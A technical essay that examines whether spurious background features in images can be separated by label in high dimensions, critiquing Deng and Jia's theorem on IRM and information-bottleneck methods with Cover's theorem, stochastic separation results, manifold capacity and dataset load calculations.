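Stochastic separation theorems seem at first to contradict this. In *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban and Tyukin (2017) prove that, under suitable conditions, a random set in d dimensions is "linearly separable" with high probability even if the number of points grows exponentially with d. In their example, a set of 2.7 million points drawn uniformly from a ball in 100 dimensions, a load of 27,000, is "linearly separable" with probability above 99%.

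The explanation lies in what they mean by a linearly separable set. They require that for each point there is some hyperplane with that point on one side and all the others on the other. Each point gets its own hyperplane. The corners of the square meet this definition, because a line can cut off any one corner, although no line separates the XOR classes. In a later paper, Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, define this property next to the separation of two classes, and state that any split of at most d + 1 points in general position is separable. That is the certainty range of the affine count. (Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, repeat the condition with the inequality the wrong way round.)

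When points are spread uniformly over a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, a single point x is easy to cut off with a hyperplane perpendicular to the line from the centre to x, placed just inside x. This hyperplane fails to separate x from another point y only if x·y ≥ x·x. Completing the square shows that this happens exactly when x lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to y. The smaller ball has a radius of at most ½, so it fills at most 1/2^d of the volume. With n other points, the chance that x falls into any of these smaller balls is therefore at most n/2^d.

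*Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer* (Sidorov and Zolotykh, 2020) proves this bound for hyperplanes of any direction, and also for points in a ball with a hollow core. In a set of n points, the chance that some point cannot be separated from the rest by a hyperplane is below n(n − 1)/2^d. In 100 dimensions, a set can therefore have about 10^14 points, all separable with 99% confidence, far more than the 2.7 million in the original example.

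Uniform points in a ball are a favourable case. For distributions in general, Grechuk and colleagues require that the tails not be heavy and that no set of small volume have a large probability. One of their bounds applies to a random point in the 100-dimensional ball whose density nowhere exceeds 3.1 × 10^12 times the uniform density. With probability 99%, a hyperplane separates this point from any given set of 828,180 other points in the ball, which need not be random. In 50 dimensions the corresponding bound covers only 91 points, and in 10 dimensions it guarantees nothing. As with Cover's count, the relevant dimension is that of the data, which may be smaller than the number of coordinates.

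Even when the theorems apply and every point can be separated from the rest, only a tiny fraction of all labellings of so many points are linearly separable. For the 2.7 million points in 100 dimensions, separating each point from the rest gives 5.4 million labellings, counting those with the labels swapped. Cover's formula limits the total number of separable labellings. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) uses a bound on sums of this kind, which here gives at most 2 × (eN/d)^d, or less than 10^487. The points have about 10^812,781 labellings altogether.

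This holds however the points are arranged. For any ε > 0, *Brains and pseudorandom generators* proves that a random labelling of any set of at least (2 + ε)d points in d dimensions is separable with probability at most e^(−γd), where γ > 0 depends only on ε. In *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, Zhang (2026) also warns that the stochastic separation theorems concern points within one dataset and do not apply directly to separating two real datasets. Zhang's own theorem for two classes assumes that their means differ, so it concerns systematic separation.

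Stochastic separation theorems are relevant to spurious features when very few examples break the spurious pattern. Suppose one coordinate g of each photograph is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, every camel stands on sand, and every cow but one stands on grass. If the remaining coordinates satisfy the conditions of such a theorem, some weights w and threshold t give w·x > t for the cow on sand and w·x < t for every camel. With a large enough A, the score w·x − t + A(g + 1) is then positive for every cow and negative for every camel. On sand the last term is zero, so the sign depends only on w·x − t, which is positive for the cow and negative for the camels. On grass the last term is 2A, which makes every score positive. The resulting hyperplane separates the two classes by the background and a coincidental difference between one cow and the camels, and the number of camels can be exponential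 in the dimension.

This stops working when exceptions make up a fixed share of the data. Suppose 200 of 2,000 photographs taken on sand show cows, and the details of the sand are unrelated to which ones do. There are about 7 × 10^280 ways to choose the 200. In 100 dimensions, hyperplanes can realise at most about 2 × 10^171 dichotomies of 2,000 points, so the chance that a hyperplane can separate the cow photographs from the rest is below one in 10^109.

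## The argument that spurious features in images can be separated by label

Deng and Jia proved a theorem about how training methods fail when spurious features are separable by label, and then argued that high dimension makes such features common. They counted environments, not photographs, which led them to conclude that spurious features in images are easy to separate. Each environment supplies just two spurious points, one per label, so photographs from a few dozen places give a few dozen pairs of points in a space of very many dimensions. If each photograph is counted as a point instead, a hyperplane in 100 dimensions has practically no chance of picking out 200 cows among 2,000 photographs by irrelevant details.

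### The model

Every image in the model has m invariant features, z_inv, and o spurious features, z_spu. A fixed hyperplane in the space of the invariant features determines the label, which is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Noise then flips the label with probability q, which is below one half. The image x is an invertible linear mixture of all m + o features, so a linear classifier can use any of them, but nothing in x marks which ones are spurious.

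Environments differ in how the features are distributed, but share a labelling rule and noise level. A training method is given data from several environments, and succeeds if its classifier has the lowest possible error in the worst test environment. The hyperplane that generated the labels has error q in every environment.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model and proved that success also requires some limit on the test environments. If there is a gap between the two classes' invariant features in training, many hyperplanes through the gap separate the classes equally well. All the animals in a test environment could fall where two of these hyperplanes disagree, and no deterministic method can guard against that. Ahuja and colleagues therefore assumed support overlap, which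 means that every value of the invariant features in a test environment also occurs in some training environment. The spurious features can still take new values.

### Three ways to choose a classifier

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training. It pools the environments and picks the classifier with the lowest average error.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method from Arjovsky and colleagues, splits the classifier into two stages. An extractor turns the image into a list of features, and a second stage predicts the label from that list. IRM allows an extractor only if the same second stage is optimal for it in every training environment. Among the allowed pairs of extractor and second stage, it selects the one with the lowest average error.

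Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this constraint with an example that predicts a number y instead of a class. A cause x₁ has variance σ², and y is x₁ plus noise of the same variance. A second feature, x₂, is y plus noise of variance 1. The best coefficient for predicting y from x₁ is 1, whatever σ² is. The best coefficient for predicting y from x₂ is σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 in an environment with σ² = 10 and 0.976 in one with σ² = 20. No single coefficient for x₂ is best in both environments, so IRM excludes x₂ as a predictor and keeps x₁.

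This constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues penalize the squared gradient of each environment's training loss with respect to the second stage. The gradient is zero when that stage is optimal. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) identifies this penalty as a form of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes, which is also common in image denoising.

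IRM has a weakness in classification that it does not have in the example with numbers. Ahuja and colleagues show it with two features that are each 0 or 1. The invariant feature x_inv equals the label, and the spurious feature x_spu usually agrees with it, more often in some environments than in others. The score x_inv + 0.5x_spu − 0.75 has the correct sign for all four combinations of values. A classifier that uses this sign makes no errors in any training environment, and since no classifier can do better, it passes IRM's test despite using x_spu. If x_spu is 10 in a new environment, the score is at least 4.25 and the classifier assigns every input to class 1.

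To rule out such classifiers, Ahuja and colleagues added an information bottleneck, a preference for extractors that keep as little information about the input as possible. They measured it by entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the extractor's output. Their method, IB-IRM, picks the extractor with the lowest entropy among those that pass IRM's invariance test and keep the average error below a set threshold. Without that test, the method becomes IB-ERM.

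Suppose that x_spu agrees with x_inv 90% of the time and that the threshold is zero. Keeping both features takes 1.47 bits, and keeping either one alone takes 1 bit. But x_spu alone misclassifies one input in ten, so IB-IRM keeps only x_inv. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the method succeeds, given support overlap, when the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus noise. The noise then makes the spurious features take more bits to record. *Invariant Graph Learning Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Frontiers Journals, 2026) develops the combination of invariance and bottleneck further for network data.

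### When the background alone separates the labels

Deng and Jia looked for cases in which the spurious features are the simpler ones. One of their counterexamples, retold with cows and camels, has a single animal feature that is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4. Positive values represent cows and negative values represent camels. The background feature is 1 for cows and −1 for camels in one training environment, and 0.5 and −0.5 in the other. In the test environment, it is −1 for cows and 1 for camels.

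A classifier that uses only the sign of the background makes no errors in training but misclassifies every test image. It passes IRM's test because no second stage can do better than zero errors. The background takes 1 bit to record in each environment and the animal feature takes 2.58 bits, so IB-IRM favors the background.

Their Theorem 2 generalizes this. Suppose that the invariant features are bounded, leave no point on the labelling hyperplane in training, and satisfy support overlap. Suppose also that one hyperplane separates the spurious features by label across all training environments together, and that in each environment the spurious features have lower entropy than the invariant ones. Then, according to the theorem, ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail. The proof is short:

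1. By assumption, there are weights u and an offset b for which u·z_spu + b is positive for every training point with label 1 and negative for every one with label 0. Because the mixture is invertible, some linear function of the image x equals this score.
2. The resulting classifier makes no training errors, so no classifier has a lower average error and it is a solution of ERM.
3. It is also the best possible classifier in each environment separately, so it passes IRM's test and is a solution of IRM.
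4. Its features have lower entropy than the invariant ones, so the bottleneck favours it.
5. In a test environment where the two classes exchange their spurious features, it is wrong about every input.

The last step requires a test environment in which the background no longer predicts the label. If all test environments resemble the training environments, the background classifier works well.

A more serious limitation is that steps 2 and 3 rely on ties. Without label noise, the classifier that uses only the invariant features also makes no training errors, and the same is true of infinitely many classifiers that mix invariant and spurious features. All of them are equally good under ERM and IRM. The proof therefore shows that minimizing training errors does not rule out the bad solution, but it does not show that training will arrive at it.

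In the counterexample, a solution of ERM can use the spurious feature and still make no test errors. One such solution is the hyperplane that separates the training data with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training point. Its score is four times the animal feature plus the background feature, which is at least 4 × 2 − 1 = 7 for a cow in the test environment and at most −7 for a camel.

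Label noise can break the tie in favour of the background classifier. Suppose noise flips a quarter of the labels and the background matches the labels after flipping, as one of Deng and Jia's three types of spurious correlation allows. The invariant classifier then has a training error of 25%, while the background classifier still has none and so does strictly better on both the ERM and IRM objectives.

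Step 4 has a gap. The theorem compares the entropy of all the invariant features with that of all the spurious ones, but an extractor can discard part of either. Let one invariant feature be 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and let another take a thousand equally likely values unrelated to anything else. Together they have about 11 bits of entropy. Let the background be 0.5 or 1.5 for cows and −0.5 or −1.5 for camels, all equally likely, which gives it 2 bits. This satisfies the theorem's conditions, so by the theorem IB-IRM must fail. Yet with the error threshold at zero, it succeeds. It keeps only the 1-bit animal feature, because every error-free linear combination that involves the background has higher entropy.

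### From few environments to separable features

Deng and Jia acknowledged that separability looks like a strong assumption, but held that it is easily met when o is large, as it commonly is for images. The reasoning has four premises:

1. In each training environment the spurious features take one fixed value for each label, so n environments supply 2n points in o dimensions.
2. These points lie at random positions.
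3. The number of environments n is less than o/2, so there are fewer than o points.
4. With high probability, a hyperplane can separate o random points in o dimensions however they are divided into two classes.

It follows that the spurious features are probably separable by label, and then Theorem 2 applies.

In premise 4, Deng and Jia claimed only that separation is highly probable. If the points come from a continuous distribution, Cover's theorem makes separation certain, because affine hyperplanes can realise every dichotomy of up to o + 1 points in general position.

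The bound in premise 3 is also cautious. With 100 spurious dimensions it allows 49 environments. Separation is certain up to 50, and for 75 environments, or 150 points, fewer than one random labelling in 100,000 is inseparable. The even-odds point is 2(o + 1) points, which is o + 1 = 101 environments, about twice the bound. (The labels here are not coin tosses, because every environment has one point of each class, but for large o this hardly moves the even-odds point.)

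Premises 1 to 3 also repair the gap in the theorem. If there are at most o + 1 points and they are in general position, the equations u·z_spu + b = 1 for all points with label 1 and u·z_spu + b = −1 for all the others have a solution, since there are at least as many unknowns as equations. The extractor's output then takes only two values, one per label, and no extractor that predicts the label without error can have lower entropy. The background classifier is therefore always a solution of IB-IRM when the threshold is zero, whatever the entropy of the invariant features.

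The first of the four premises is the most restrictive. Deng and Jia's general description of this type of correlation lets the spurious features vary within an environment, and two points per environment is a special case. If every photograph has its own background, each photograph counts as a separate point. Ten thousand photographs from each of two places then give 20,000 points, and the probability of separating them by chance reaches one half only at about 10,000 spurious dimensions, even though n is still 2. Whether real photographs satisfy premises 1 and 2 is an empirical question.

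### An earlier threshold for the number of environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski had already found in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that IRM needs more environments than spurious dimensions. Their result does not assume that each environment has only two spurious points or that the spurious features are separable.

In the model used by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the label y is 1 or −1. The spurious features in environment e follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², where μ_e and σ_e² depend on the environment. The invariant features follow a similar distribution that is the same in every environment. The model assumes unlimited data from each environment, so no pattern in the data can be a coincidence of a small sample.

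If n is greater than o, then under mild conditions every linear extractor that passes IRM's test ignores the spurious features. If n is at most o and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some extractor passes the test, uses the spurious features, and has a lower training error than the best invariant classifier. The construction uses a direction p with p·μ_e = cσ_e² in every environment, for some constant c. These are n equations in o unknowns, so a solution exists. Along this direction the best weight for the spurious signal is 2c in every environment, even if the signal's strength varies, so the extractor passes IRM's test.

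The algebra is almost the same as in Deng and Jia's argument. The threshold is o rather than o/2 because the means of the two classes mirror each other here, so each environment imposes one equation instead of two. But the distributions of the two classes overlap, and no hyperplane separates them. This makes Rosenfeld and colleagues' result the stronger argument that IRM fails in high dimensions. They also show that a classifier that uses only the spurious signal can pass the test and do better in training than the invariant one if that signal is strong enough.

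Arjovsky and colleagues had given their own guarantee for predicting numbers. It requires about d − r + d/r sufficiently diverse environments, where r is the number of independent features that the extractor keeps. With d = 150,528 for an ImageNet photograph and r = 10, that is more than 165,000 environments. They called the theorem pessimistic and reported that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

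### What the experiments tested

Deng and Jia trained classifiers on a variant of the synthetic cow and camel images described earlier, using five numbers to represent the animal and five to represent the background. In the separable version, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. In the inseparable version, some animals stand on the other background. Deng and Jia tested each version with and without a linear embedding, which is an extra linear layer in front of the classifier. The table gives the average test error without label noise. An error of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

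| Background | Linear embedding | Method | 1 environment | 3 environments | 6 environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | Yes | ERM | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Separable | Yes | IB-ERM | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Inseparable | Yes | ERM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Inseparable | Yes | IB-ERM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Separable | No | ERM | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Separable | No | IB-ERM | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
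| Inseparable | No | ERM | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Inseparable | No | IB-ERM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

With the embedding, the results seem to confirm the theorem's main idea that ERM fails when the background separates the labels and succeeds when it does not. Without the embedding, ERM does equally badly in both cases. Ahuja and colleagues found similar results on the original version of this dataset, where ERM had an error of 0.42 and IB-ERM had an error of 0.00 in three environments.

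Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single linear map, so the embedding adds no new hyperplanes. The difference between 0.00 and 0.50 must come from how training proceeds. The animal signal is a hundred times weaker than the background signal, and training without the embedding probably ends before the weights on the animal have grown large enough. Ahuja and colleagues describe a similar delay in their two-feature example, where gradient descent eventually learns to ignore the spurious feature, but very slowly.

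Another of Deng and Jia's synthetic datasets shows that ERM does not always fail when spurious features separate the labels. Its spurious features have lower entropy than the invariant ones but a much smaller margin. ERM had an average error of only 0.16 to 0.18, while IB-ERM, which favors low-entropy features, did no better than guessing.

All these datasets have five spurious dimensions, and where the spurious features separate the labels, the separation is systematic and by design. The experiments show how training methods respond to separable backgrounds, but they cannot show that high dimension produces them.

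The remaining experiment uses coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues coloured red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment, in 90% in the other, and in only 10% in the test environment. Test accuracies in the version of Deng and Jia were:

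| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 9.9% |
| IB-ERM | 9.9% |
| IRM | 20.4% |
| IB-IRM | 43.8% |
| Deng and Jia's method | 60.0% |

An accuracy of 9.9% is almost exactly what a classifier that uses only the colour would get. But the colour does not match the label in 10% to 20% of the training images, so it does not separate the labels and Theorem 2 does not apply. A simpler explanation for ERM's reliance on colour is that colour predicts the training labels with about 85% accuracy on average, compared with 75% for the digit. IRM's low accuracy may also depend on tuning, since Ahuja and colleagues cite a 50% improvement over ERM on the original dataset, which was built the same way.

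The paper appeared in the journal *Entropy* in January 2023 with the theorem and the high-dimension claim intact. In the public review record of Deng and Jia, one reviewer objected that the experiments used only synthetic data and asked for something realistic. Another called the paper's premise faulty, doubting that the invariant features in training and test data would ever fail to overlap. None of the comments in the record addresses the claim about high dimension.

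### Asking about counterfactual examples

Deng and Jia's own remedy uses information from outside the training sample to break the tie. Their method, counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck, first runs IB-ERM and finds which directions in the input space the resulting extractor uses. It then makes two copies of one training example and changes only those directions, setting them to a large negative value in one copy and a large positive value in the other. A person labels both copies. If the labels differ, the extractor has found a feature that matters, and the method keeps it. If the labels agree, the directions are spurious, so the method deletes them from the data and starts again. Deng and Jia prove that this succeeds in their linear model even with a single training environment. On a dataset where ERM had an average error of 0.40 to 0.49, the method had an error of 0.00.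 However, it requires someone to label artificial inputs. This is easy when the data consist of ten numbers with a known rule, but a photograph changed by a large amount along an arbitrary direction in pixel space may not look like a cow, a camel or anything else.

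## Whether real images meet the theorem's conditions

Deng and Jia reduce the scenery of each training environment to two points, one for cows and one for camels. A real pasture looks different in every photograph because the light, weather and camera position change. Real datasets also vary greatly in the number of photographs per dimension, and their labels are not assigned at random.

### Clouds in place of points

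Theorem 2 requires a hyperplane that separates all the values the spurious features can take with one label from all those they can take with the other. Cover's theorem counts the labellings of N points that a hyperplane can separate, but if the scenery varies continuously, the features can take infinitely many values. The hyperplane then has to keep a whole cloud of points on one side for each combination of label and environment.

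Neuroscientists studying vision met the same problem. A dog seen from different angles produces different activity in the brain, and they call the cloud of these responses an object manifold. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) asked how many such clouds a hyperplane can separate when each cloud as a whole gets a random label. That number divided by the number of dimensions is the manifold capacity, which for single points equals Cover's value of 2.

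The worst case is a cloud that fills a flat surface of k dimensions, such as an endless line (k = 1) or plane (k = 2). A hyperplane can keep such a surface on one side only if the two are parallel, so the weights must be orthogonal to k directions for each cloud. N clouds in general position therefore remove Nk of the d dimensions. Each cloud projects to a single point in the remaining dimensions, so the number of separable labellings is C(N, d − Nk). The chance of separation is one half when N = 2(d − Nk), which gives a capacity of N/d = 2/(1 + 2k).

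Real clouds are bounded, so their capacity lies between 2/(1 + 2k) and 2. For ten-dimensional clouds in a 10,000-dimensional space, that range is about 950 to 20,000 clouds.

A similar count gives a version of Deng and Jia's condition for clouds. Suppose each of the 2n clouds of spurious values lies in a k-dimensional flat surface. To give one cloud a constant score of 1 or −1, the weights and the offset must satisfy k + 1 linear equations. There are o weights and one offset, so in general position a solution exists whenever 2n(k + 1) ≤ o + 1. With 100 spurious dimensions, the limit falls from 50 environments to 10 if the scenery varies in four directions (k = 4).

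The size of the clouds matters too. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, restates a result by the physicist Elizabeth Gardner about separating random points with a margin of at least κ. If every coordinate is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the capacity per dimension is

1 / ∫ (t + κ)² φ(t) dt, with t running from −κ to infinity,

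where φ is the standard bell curve. A hyperplane keeps a distance of at least κ from a point exactly when it does not cut into the ball of radius κ around that point. The formula therefore also gives the capacity for balls that extend in every dimension. It is 2 for κ = 0, 0.52 for κ = 1 and 0.20 for κ = 2. In 10,000 dimensions the centres of the balls are about 141 units apart, yet a radius of just 1 reduces the number of balls that a hyperplane can separate from 20,000 to about 5,200.

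Clouds that extend in only a few directions reduce the capacity less. A ball of radius R in k of the d dimensions typically reaches only about R√(k/d) towards a hyperplane, so it has roughly the same effect as a full ball of that smaller radius. If k is 25 and d is 10,000, the capacity falls to 5,200 only when the radius reaches 20. This agrees with Chung and colleagues, who find that capacity changes from high to low at a radius proportional to 1/√k.

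For clouds of irregular shape, Chung and colleagues define an effective radius and an effective dimension, and show that the capacity is close to that of balls with the same radius and dimension. Both values depend on the parts of the cloud that touch the separating hyperplane, as *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) explains. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) finds that capacity also falls as radius and dimension increase when the task is to predict a number instead of a class. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes a method for estimating capacity from real data without computing the radius or dimension. It finds how many dimensions are needed to separate the given clouds under the given labellings, and divides the number of clouds by that number.

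Zhang partly defends Deng and Jia. The pictures in a category vary in a limited number of factors, such as pose, so the dimension of the category's cloud stays bounded however many features describe each picture. If the clouds also stay small or flat, the number of clouds that a hyperplane can separate grows in proportion to d. Deng and Jia's requirement that there be few environments relative to the number of spurious dimensions then still applies, but with a stricter limit on the number of environments.

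Adding dimensions does not help if the clouds overlap. When 80% or 90% of the cows stand on grass, as in the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the same stretch of sand could have either animal on it. The sets of possible sandy backgrounds for the two labels are then identical, and Theorem 2 does not apply. Strictly speaking, it does not apply to the synthetic backgrounds that Deng and Jia treat as separable either, because they contain Gaussian noise, which can take any value, so a grass background could in principle look exactly like sand. This hardly matters in practice, since a hyperplane based on the sum of the five background numbers misclassifies fewer than one background in a trillion.

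Training uses only a finite sample, so it is reasonable to require a hyperplane to separate only the backgrounds in that sample. The parts of Deng and Jia's proof about training still hold under this requirement, but each photograph with its own background now counts as a separate point.

### How many photographs there are per dimension

The table gives the load for some widely used image datasets. CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Waterbirds consists of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land and water. The table's last row uses the 2,048 numbers that a common type of image network computes for each picture just before its final, linear step. The last column assumes that the labels are assigned by fair coin tosses and that the points are in general position.

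| Data | Training images | Dimensions | Load | Are random labels separable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 50,000 | 3,072 | 16.3 | Practically never |
| ImageNet, pixels | 1,281,167 | 150,528 | 8.5 | Practically never |
| Waterbirds, pixels | 4,795 | 150,528 | 0.03 | Always |
| Waterbirds, network features | 4,795 | 2,048 | 2.3 | Practically never |

For CIFAR-10, the probability that a hyperplane separates randomly labelled images is below one in 10^10,000, and for ImageNet it is smaller still. The number of points in the last row is much closer to the capacity, which is 4,098 points for affine separation in 2,048 dimensions. But the probability there is still only about 3 in 10^24, because in that many dimensions it falls very sharply above the capacity.

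Deng and Jia remark that separability is easy in high dimension, as with image data. Their remark is therefore true of the Waterbirds pixels but false of the other three cases. ImageNet and Waterbirds images have the same number of pixels, but ImageNet has 267 times as many images.

The load also depends on the task. ImageNet has a thousand classes with an average of 1,281 training images each. Telling two classes apart involves about 2,560 images in 150,528 dimensions, a load of 0.017. At that load, a hyperplane can realise any labelling of the images if they are in general position. So a study of cows and camels with a few thousand photographs may well meet the condition, even though the full ImageNet collection does not.

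These loads are the most favourable ones for Deng and Jia because they are calculated as if every dimension of the image were available. The argument needs a hyperplane that uses only the spurious features, and there are fewer spurious features than dimensions.

It is also unclear which dimensions of a photograph are spurious. In Deng and Jia's linear model, some fixed weighted sums of pixel values depend only on the background. In real photographs, a pixel that shows sand in one may show a camel's leg in another. An experimenter can cut out the animals and use what is left, but cutting them out is not a linear operation. Deng and Jia note that their results give no guarantee for non-linear cases.

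### Photographs that do not fill their space

Points in an r-dimensional subspace have as many separable dichotomies as points in r dimensions, so the number of pixels can be misleading. For example, enlarging the CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels by interpolation does not change which labellings are separable, apart from the effects of rounding. Interpolation is linear, since it computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, so the enlarged images still span at most 3,072 dimensions. Computing the load from the 150,528 numbers in each enlarged image would give 0.33 instead of 16.3.

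This suggests an objection to the whole argument. If a hyperplane could use only 43 dimensions, the top of Pope and colleagues' estimate for ImageNet, its capacity would be fewer than a hundred photographs.

The objection fails because Cover's theorem depends on how many dimensions the points span, not on how many variables generate them. Consider the 100 pictures that each have 100 pixels, one white and the rest black, with the white pixel in a different position each time. A single variable, the position of the white pixel, generates them all. But each picture is white where all the others are black, so the pictures are linearly independent, and for every way of labelling them with two classes, some hyperplane separates the classes. Distinct points on the moment curve, which is also one-dimensional, likewise have the full number of separable labellings given by Cover's theorem.

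Häberle and Bölcskei turn this distinction into a theorem. They study data on a low-dimensional set, which may be curved and have several components. They choose the components so that every piece of a component, unless it is negligibly small, spans as many dimensions as the whole component. They define the set's separating capacity as the largest N such that, for almost every choice of N points from the set, at least half of the dichotomies are separable. For hyperplanes through the origin, they prove that this capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. An r-dimensional subspace has capacity 2r, whereas the moment curve in d dimensions has capacity 2d.

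They also compare sets of different shapes. If one set is spread out in at least as many directions as another, in a sense they define precisely, and the points are distributed over the components of both sets in the same way, the first has at least as many separable dichotomies. Another result concerns sparse vectors, which have at most s nonzero entries. The number of separable dichotomies then depends on s and on how the points are distributed over the possible patterns of zeros, but not directly on the number of entries. Photographs are often approximately sparse after a wavelet transform, which describes an image by its details at different scales.

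The smallest component determines the capacity, so the capacity can be far too low for a typical sample. Consider points on the 100 coordinate axes of a 100-dimensional space. Each axis spans one dimension, so the capacity is 2. Three points on the same axis have only two separable dichotomies out of eight, and the definition of capacity has to allow for that case. But if there is one point on each axis, all 2^100 dichotomies are separable. For a given set of photographs, it is better to test the sample directly.

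When there are no more than d + 1 photographs, one can test whether every labelling is separable by appending a 1 to each list of pixel values and checking whether the resulting lists are linearly independent. If they are, an affine function can give the photographs any set of scores, so every labelling is separable. If they are not, at least one labelling fails. For example, three exposures of the same patch of sand with pixel values in the exact ratio 1:2:3 lie on a line, so no hyperplane can separate the middle one from the other two. Sensor noise and rounding usually break such exact relations in real photographs, though the hyperplane may then have to rely on very small differences.

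If the same background occurs with both a cow and a camel, the backgrounds can't be separated by label in any number of dimensions, just as with duplicate photographs. How often this happens depends on how one describes the background. In Waterbirds, the same background occurs with both labels if it is recorded only as "land" or "water", because 240 of the 4,795 birds are on the background that doesn't match their type. If backgrounds are recorded as thousands of pixel values, two are identical only if someone has used the same photograph twice.

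Deng and Jia's inseparable datasets are close to the first description. In the first three environments, 95%, 97% and 99% of the animals stand on their usual background. The five background numbers for a cow on sand come from the same distribution as those for a camel on sand, and a hyperplane in five dimensions can make little use of accidental differences between them. With hundreds of thousands of background numbers and only a few thousand pictures, the same percentages would not prevent separation.

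### Labels that are not random

Robert Duin, a researcher in pattern recognition, describes on the blog 37steps how he used to teach Cover's theorem. A hundred training objects in a hundred dimensions lie on a common hyperplane, and one can tilt it slightly so that each object is on the desired side. Since this works for any labels, he concluded that there was no reason to expect such a classifier to work on new objects. This led to the rule of thumb that the number of features should be at most half the number of training objects. Duin taught this for 25 years, then stopped because neural networks and other classifiers kept giving good results with more features than the rule allowed.

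He still accepts the mathematics but now rejects its application. People choose problems and measurements for which the labels make sense, and similar objects tend to belong to the same class. Random labellings are very improbable in practice.

Duin's objection was about performance on new data, but it also applies to separability. It makes no difference for up to d + 1 points in general position, because every labelling is separable. Between d + 1 and 2(d + 1) points, random labels are separable more often than not, so meaningful labels can be only slightly more likely to be separable, but they can be much less likely. For example, if one class consists of average backgrounds and the other of extreme ones, an average background may lie among the extreme ones, where no hyperplane can separate it from them. Above 2(d + 1) points, random labels soon have almost no chance of being separable,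 while meaningful ones still can be.

*On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) shows how large this advantage can be. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and the training set has about 6,000 images of each digit, so any pair of digits has a load of 14 to 17. For each of the 45 pairs, Hajnal used linear programming, which either finds a separating hyperplane or proves that none exists. Of these pairs, 38 were separable. The seven exceptions were 8 paired with 2, 3 or 5, 9 paired with 4 or 7, and 3 paired with 2 or 5. The 3s and 7s are separable, but a random labelling of the same 12,396 images would have less than a one in 10^2,400 chance of being separable. The same 38 pairs remained separable when Hajnal added the 10,000 test images, so their separation is probably systematic.

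Sample size affects separability even for such meaningful labels. Hajnal found that no digit is separable from all the others in the training set of 60,000 images (a load of 77), but seven of the ten digits are separable in the smaller test set (a load of 13). All 45 pairs of digits are separable in the test set, including the seven pairs that are not separable in the training set.

Similarity within a class helps because it leaves the hyperplane fewer things to separate. If all photographs in a cluster share a label, the clusters correspond to the clouds that Chung and colleagues studied, and separability depends on the number of clusters per dimension. But similarity does not guarantee separation. Suppose camels stand on dark rock or pale sand, and cows stand on grass of medium brightness. Similar backgrounds then always have the same label, but no brightness threshold separates the animals.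 Adding a second measurement, such as colour, may solve the problem, because three small clusters are easy to separate if they do not lie on a line.

Two large clusters can be separable along a single direction. Suppose the two classes' scores along that direction follow bell curves whose means are nine standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the means then misclassifies about 3.4 images in a million, so a sample of 12,000 has about a 96% chance of being separable. When grass and sand differ this clearly, the background separates the labels because the scenery differs, not because the data has many dimensions.

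Pictures that look obviously different do not always have a gap of this kind between them. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) tested whether a hyperplane can tell which of two datasets an image comes from. A hyperplane could separate MNIST digits from Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures. But for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the fitted hyperplane misclassified about 18% and 15% of the images. People can easily tell an animal or a vehicle from a house number, but a weighted sum of pixel values does not fully capture the difference.

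When a feature is spurious, its labels are usually partly meaningful and partly random. The type of scenery goes with the animal, but which animals are the exceptions may have nothing to do with the details of the scenery. Again, g is 1 on grass and −1 on sand. A hyperplane separates cows from camels if the score w·x + Ag is positive for cows and negative for camels. Multiplying this score by g gives g(w·x) + A, which must be positive for every animal on its usual background and negative for every exception. The task is therefore to separate the exceptions from the rest, with A as a free threshold.

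This is easier than separating two classes of equal size. Chung and colleagues note that if a small fraction f of random points is in the minority class, the capacity per dimension grows as 1/(f|ln f|). For the 5% of exceptions in Waterbirds, this is between six and seven points per dimension, about three times Cover's value, while the load of the network features is only 2.3. If the exceptions are random and the features are roughly Gaussian, a hyperplane can probably separate the Waterbirds labels using the type of background and coincidental details, even though it would fail on labels from fair coin tosses. The advantage is smaller for clouds. Once f times the square of their radius is large, the capacity falls to about 1/k, however rare the exceptions are.

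### When the argument goes through

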